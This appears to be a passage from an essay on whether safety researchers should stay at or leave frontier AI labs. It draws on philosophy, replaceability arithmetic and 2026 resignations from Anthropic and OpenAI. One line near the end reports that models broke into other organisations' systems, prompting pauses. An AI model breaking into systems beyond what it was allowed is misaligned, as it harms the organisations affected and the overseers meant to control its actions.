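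California also bans retaliation against employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law. This protection may now cover employees who refuse to help break a lab's own commitments, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks. For example, if a framework rules out releasing a model before a certain test and the lab skips the test, an engineer who refuses to help with the release has a good argument that the law protects them.

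That right would be narrow. In 2019 a California appeals court held that employees who refuse to take part in an activity must show that it would have broken the law, while employees who report one need only reasonably believe that it is illegal. If Ines's lab has promised only "appropriate" safeguards, she may not be able to show that the release would break the law. She could then be safer helping with the release and reporting it afterward than refusing to take part, which is a bad incentive if the release can't be undone.

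A lab could fix this itself without giving anyone a veto. It could promise not to punish researchers who decline to work on a release for safety reasons, as long as they give notice when they can, put their reasons in writing and hand over their files. The promise would not cover work that is already protecting people, such as monitoring, until someone else has taken it over. Jonas could also use it to decline work on a safeguard he thought was pointless, if the lab had time to find someone else to build it.

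## Should a researcher who thinks the company unsafe stay or leave?

A right to decline particular releases is enough for Ines while she trusts the rest of the lab. If she comes to think the whole company is unsafe, nearly all her work there may support it, including her safety tests. She can resign, but somebody else will probably take her job, and that person may be less careful.

### George and Joseph Rotblat

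The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar choice famous in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The chemist says that the research will go on whether or not George joins, and that if he refuses, the post will go to someone with no scruples who will probably push the work along faster.

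If only results matter, George should take the job, because his family will have an income and the weapons will be developed more slowly. Williams thinks he should refuse. He argues that each of us is "specially responsible for what he does", and that demanding George abandon one of his deepest convictions because of how a stranger would behave attacks his integrity. Critics reply that refusing is self-indulgent, because George protects his own purity while the faster research kills people. Williams later answered that someone can refuse work because it is abhorrent without thinking about their own purity. This answers the charge of self-indulgence, but not the objection that the faster research would kill people.

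The physicist Joseph Rotblat had misgivings about atomic weapons, but he joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first and thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he left within weeks. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled that security officers had suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and that he had agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

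Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project had no visible effect on the bomb, which the project tested seven months later. He had more influence afterwards as a campaigner against nuclear weapons, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

George's case is about integrity, because he would refuse the work even though the results would be worse. Rotblat accepted work that troubled him for the sake of a result, and left when Germany had given up its bomb project and the work was no longer needed. A researcher who joined a lab to stop a less responsible rival from winning is more like Rotblat, and ought to be able to say what would make their work no longer necessary for that purpose.

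Integrity can also be a reason to stay. Someone who has spent ten years trying to make AI safe might feel that walking away from the most dangerous models would betray that work.

### What one researcher changes

According to the replaceability argument, a researcher deciding whether to leave should count only the difference between what she would do in the job and what her replacement would do. Suppose the lab's models will have 20 serious flaws over the next two years. Ines would catch each flaw with probability 0.30 and her replacement with probability 0.25, so on average Ines would catch six and her replacement five. Her staying would therefore stop only one more flaw on average, although she might credit her work with stopping all six.

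The harm from her leaving depends heavily on who replaces her and when. The table assumes that the flaws are equally serious and appear at a steady rate.

| If Ines leaves | Flaws caught out of 20 | Cost of leaving | Share of the missed flaws her departure must get fixed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab replaces her at once | 5 | 1 | 7% |
| The post stays empty for six months | 3.75 | 2.25 | 14% |
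| A careless replacement catches 10% | 2 | 4 | 22% |
| The lab never replaces her | 0 | 6 | 30% |

In the first row, the replacement misses 15 flaws, so a public resignation does as much good as staying if it leads somebody to fix one of them. It could also make other labs more careful. If five labs each miss 15 flaws, fixing any one of the 75 would be enough. A silent resignation like Rotblat's can't prompt such fixes, although Ines might still do more good in her next job.

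Nobody knows these quantities. If the replacement would catch 30% of the flaws, Ines's leaving wouldn't change how many are caught, but if the figure is 20%, her leaving would let through twice as many extra flaws as she thought. Telling a 30% success rate from a 25% one by the usual statistical standards would require watching each of them look for about 1,250 flaws. Ines can't even guess well, because she hasn't met her replacement and has an obvious reason to overrate herself. It is harder still to predict whether managers would act on what either of them found, or what effect the publicity would have.

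The argument can also favor leaving for people who make models more capable. George would work on weapons reluctantly, so their development would go more slowly if he took the job. But a gifted engineer who trains new models may work faster than the next candidate, even with serious doubts about the work. If faster progress is dangerous, that is a reason for the engineer to leave.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

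The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He took it seriously, but thought people who use it often overlook the side effects of what they do. For example, a refusal may encourage others to refuse, so the next person may not take the job.

Glover also argued that a share of a harm counts even when it is too small to notice. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one person's bowl, each has clearly left somebody hungry. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a difference that any villager could notice. So an engineer can't dismiss bringing a dangerous model forward by an hour, and Ines can't dismiss her five percentage points.

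This doesn't help if another bandit is waiting to take exactly the same beans, since refusing would then save none of them. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), denies that the second bandit's presence would excuse the first. He discusses the 1945 bombing of Dresden, which involved about 8,000 airmen. The firestorm would have happened even if any one of them had not taken part. Kutz holds each airman accountable for what they did together, "independently of the actual difference I make", because each intended to play a part in it.

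On this view, an engineer who helps a lab build a model recklessly can't escape responsibility by arguing that someone else would have taken the job. It is less clear what Ines is taking part in, because she wants to stop dangerous releases but knows that the lab also uses her reports to justify its launches. An army doctor in an unjust war has a similar problem, since healing soldiers helps the army fight. Most people would not condemn the doctor, so a person's role in a project seems to matter as well as the project itself.

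Kutz gives Ines a reason to leave that doesn't depend on her replacement, but it can be outweighed by reasons to stay. If she expects an additional dangerous flaw to go uncaught without her, avoiding complicity seems a weak justification to offer the people that flaw harms.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave it, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice.

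Exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Hirschman saw this in Nigeria, where the railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers most likely to complain switched to lorries, and because the railways could rely on public money, losing those customers put little pressure on them to improve. A rich lab might likewise find it easier to replace its critics than to address their concerns.

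Suppose six members of a ten-person safety team oppose a launch. The three most worried resign, and only one of their three replacements shares their view. Opposition falls from six to four, so the team now supports the launch, although nobody has changed their mind.

Being able to leave can also give researchers more influence inside the company, since managers have more reason to listen to people they might lose. OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave. But the threat only works if people would sometimes carry it out, and a researcher who has decided never to leave has little to bargain with.

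Hirschman also saw that people can't fully exit some organisations. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among people educated in state schools. A researcher who quits a dangerous lab is no safer from its models, and so has a reason to stay and argue even when things are going badly. Hirschman warned that this reasoning can keep people in place indefinitely, because the worse the organisation becomes, the more it seems to need them.

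Some American officials who doubted the Vietnam War stayed in the government. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, listening politely but discounting their objections because everyone knew in advance what they would say. A safety researcher could easily end up in the same role. Researchers can check for this by asking when one of their objections last changed a decision.

### Five resignations in 2026

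The people who left in 2026 had different jobs and different reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, left Anthropic on 9 February. He wrote in his resignation letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, in the company and in society. He wanted to contribute "in a way that feels fully in my integrity" and was thinking of studying poetry.

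This is close to Williams's argument. Sharma praised his colleagues and did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular promise. He said he would have liked to share internal documents he had written about transparency and accountability, but confidentiality agreements prevented it. Readers therefore learned that he felt pressure to set aside "what matters most", but not what the pressure was.

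Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, left the same week, as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay that DT Next republished, she said she didn't think advertising was immoral. OpenAI had promised to label advertisements clearly, put them below ChatGPT's answers and keep them from influencing those answers. Hitzig expected the first version of the advertisements to follow these rules. But she thought the company was building an "economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules", as she believed Facebook had done.

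She objected that the company couldn't be relied on to keep its commitments. Unlike Sharma, she proposed alternatives, such as a board with binding authority over how the company uses people's conversations for advertising. She had decided that OpenAI had stopped asking "the questions I'd joined to help answer", which is a good reason to think that speaking up inside the company no longer has an effect.

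Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not understood what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

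According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about the future. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake.

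Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so it is hard to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value, though he still held equity in OpenAI. His job was to make models more capable, so his departure didn't remove a safety check, and the replaceability argument gave him little reason to stay.

Joe Benton worked on Anthropic's safety team until late August. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes safety researchers who feel trapped. If they stop, "other, less conscientious people take their place", but if they carry on, they risk taking part in enormous harm.

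Benton moved to METR, which evaluates the labs from outside, so he didn't have to choose between his safety work and leaving. He thinks governments won't find the will to restrain AI development while the frontier is "invisible to everyone outside the companies", and he wants labs to report more incidents and submit to independent assessments. With the invented numbers, an outside evaluator who helps several labs catch one or two more flaws each could easily do more good than Ines does by staying. But outside evaluators depend on the labs for access, and not every researcher can get such a job.

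David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn after three and a half years. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). In The Atlantic, he criticised OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

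If Robinson is right, a better safety report would not have fixed the problem, so his skill at writing such reports was a weak reason to stay. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That could be true without answering him, since his complaint was that the company strengthens its practices after something goes wrong.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded when the Associated Press asked about Coxon's resignation (Huamani, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Nolan reports that executives at both companies offer a more general defence. They say safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models usually follow their users' intentions better. But they accept that failures can be more serious when they do happen,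 which also worries Robinson.

### The case for staying

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered Coxon's post within hours. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), but he stayed at the company.

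The closest his post came to giving a reason was his belief that Anthropic "is trying its best". *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an earlier essay that Hubinger posted as evhub, suggests another. In it, he was quite positive about current models but very worried about future ones. Someone with that view may think that the most important safety work is still ahead and that they should be at the company when it comes.

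Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about most of the facts. Both think the danger is extreme, and Coxon doesn't deny that people at Anthropic are trying to reduce it. They disagree about whether trying from inside a race makes the race less dangerous. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who stayed, posted a thread in a personal capacity saying that developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers. Only the second of these reasons could also justify continuing.

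The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a fuller case when he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of Claude, its AI model. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and says that no private company should be able to impose that risk. He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading lab can study frightening behaviour in the newest models, share the evidence and set an example for the industry. He is wary of counting on Anthropic to do these things when they would cost it a lot of money.

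Carlsmith also argues that someone can rightly work for a company that does harm overall. A particular job there may do good, although the first guess should be that a new employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing and so adds to the harm. He thinks the work of several safety researchers he knows is both useful and permissible. Kutz would presumably ask what else those researchers take part in.

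He takes seriously the risk that a job at a lab could change what a person believes, limit what they say in public, and make outsiders trust the company more than they should. Before joining Anthropic, he agreed with the company that he would need its approval only for public writing about his own work there, and he says he would treat losing his ability to write as a strong reason to leave. He also planned his finances so that he could afford to leave. An Anthropic employee who commented on the essay thought that friends and colleagues distort people's views far more than equity does. If so, giving up equity is not enough to protect someone's judgement, and they also need to keep talking to people who think they should quit.

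OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence for staying. If everyone willing to report its bad test results had already left, the company might have released it.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind current AI, made the best-known appeal to leave. In October, he told researchers who truly prioritise safety that "it is time for you to leave frontier AI companies" (*Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, 2026). He says he used to believe what he needed to in order to keep doing work he loved. He rejects the argument that a responsible company has to win the race, because he thinks no company or country is ready to build such systems safely.

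Bengio also concedes that there are "real reasons to continue". Lab employees have far more information and resources than the public, and he says he isn't judging those who stay. But he argues that their safety work isn't slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

The last point could reverse the result for Ines. Suppose her work makes the lab so confident that it releases a tenth more models, with 22 serious flaws among them instead of 20. She catches 30%, so about 15.4 get through. With her less reassuring replacement, 15 of 20 would get through, and the public would be slightly better off without her. Nobody has measured whether safety teams speed up launches this much, either.

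Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safe AI, which he says needs "people like you". This gives him an interest in the answer, just as Hubinger's job gives Hubinger one, but LawZero also gives researchers somewhere to go if they leave.

Calling on everyone who prioritises safety to leave is different from advising one person to leave. If Ines alone leaves, a fairly careful person can replace her, but if they all leave, the replacements will come from people who don't prioritise safety, and the third row of the table becomes more realistic. On the other hand, a mass departure could delay a launch, which one resignation can't, because labs need people who can test models and write legally required reports. The worst result might be a slow trickle of resignations, too few at any time to stop a launch but enough over several years to remove most of the dissent.

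### What the departures changed

Attention is the easiest effect to show. Forlini (2026) reported that Coxon's post had more than 150 million views after two days, but complained that it left the public anxious without telling anyone what to do. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023, and thought this one differed in its reach and political timing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI had become a central issue in the November midterm elections.

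Hubinger's support also helped make the warning "vastly more explosive", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Coxon's exit was harder to dismiss because a senior colleague who had stayed could confirm much of what he said. This suggests that staying and leaving can support each other, though it is only one case.

The resignations are much harder to connect to changes in policy. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, but he was already calling for regulation. The alarm in September might have contributed to Anthropic's training delay in November, though Amodei called the delay voluntary. Both companies had also paused some work before Coxon left, after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Nolan reports that concern among staff played a part in those pauses. The employees who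 signed the July letter had expressed that concern without resigning.

There seems to be no public account of who took over the work of any of the five who left, or how well their successors do it. Without one, nobody can check the replaceability argument's central claim, that someone less careful will fill the post. A replacement is also not guaranteed, since OpenAI dissolved Jan Leike's team after he resigned in 2024.

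The rest of the evidence is anecdote, and probably misleading in both directions. People who leave quietly are harder to find than those who resign publicly. Confidentiality may prevent someone who stays and stops a bad launch from saying so, and someone who stays and gradually stops objecting may not notice. A lab's board could learn more by interviewing everyone who leaves a safety job and checking a year later whether the problems they described were still there.

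A researcher who has to decide now can at least write down what would make them leave, while they still feel free to go, and give a copy to a friend outside the lab. Then they don't have to judge their own case afresh each time the company does something alarming. The conditions should be things they could observe, such as the lab releasing a model over the safety team's written objections, or a manager asking them to leave a bad result out of a report. For someone who joined because of the race with rival labs, one condition should be that the rivals have agreed to stop. Rotblat had a condition of this kind and left the Manhattan Project when it was met, but most of the scientists who had shared his fear of a German bomb stayed after the fear had gone.
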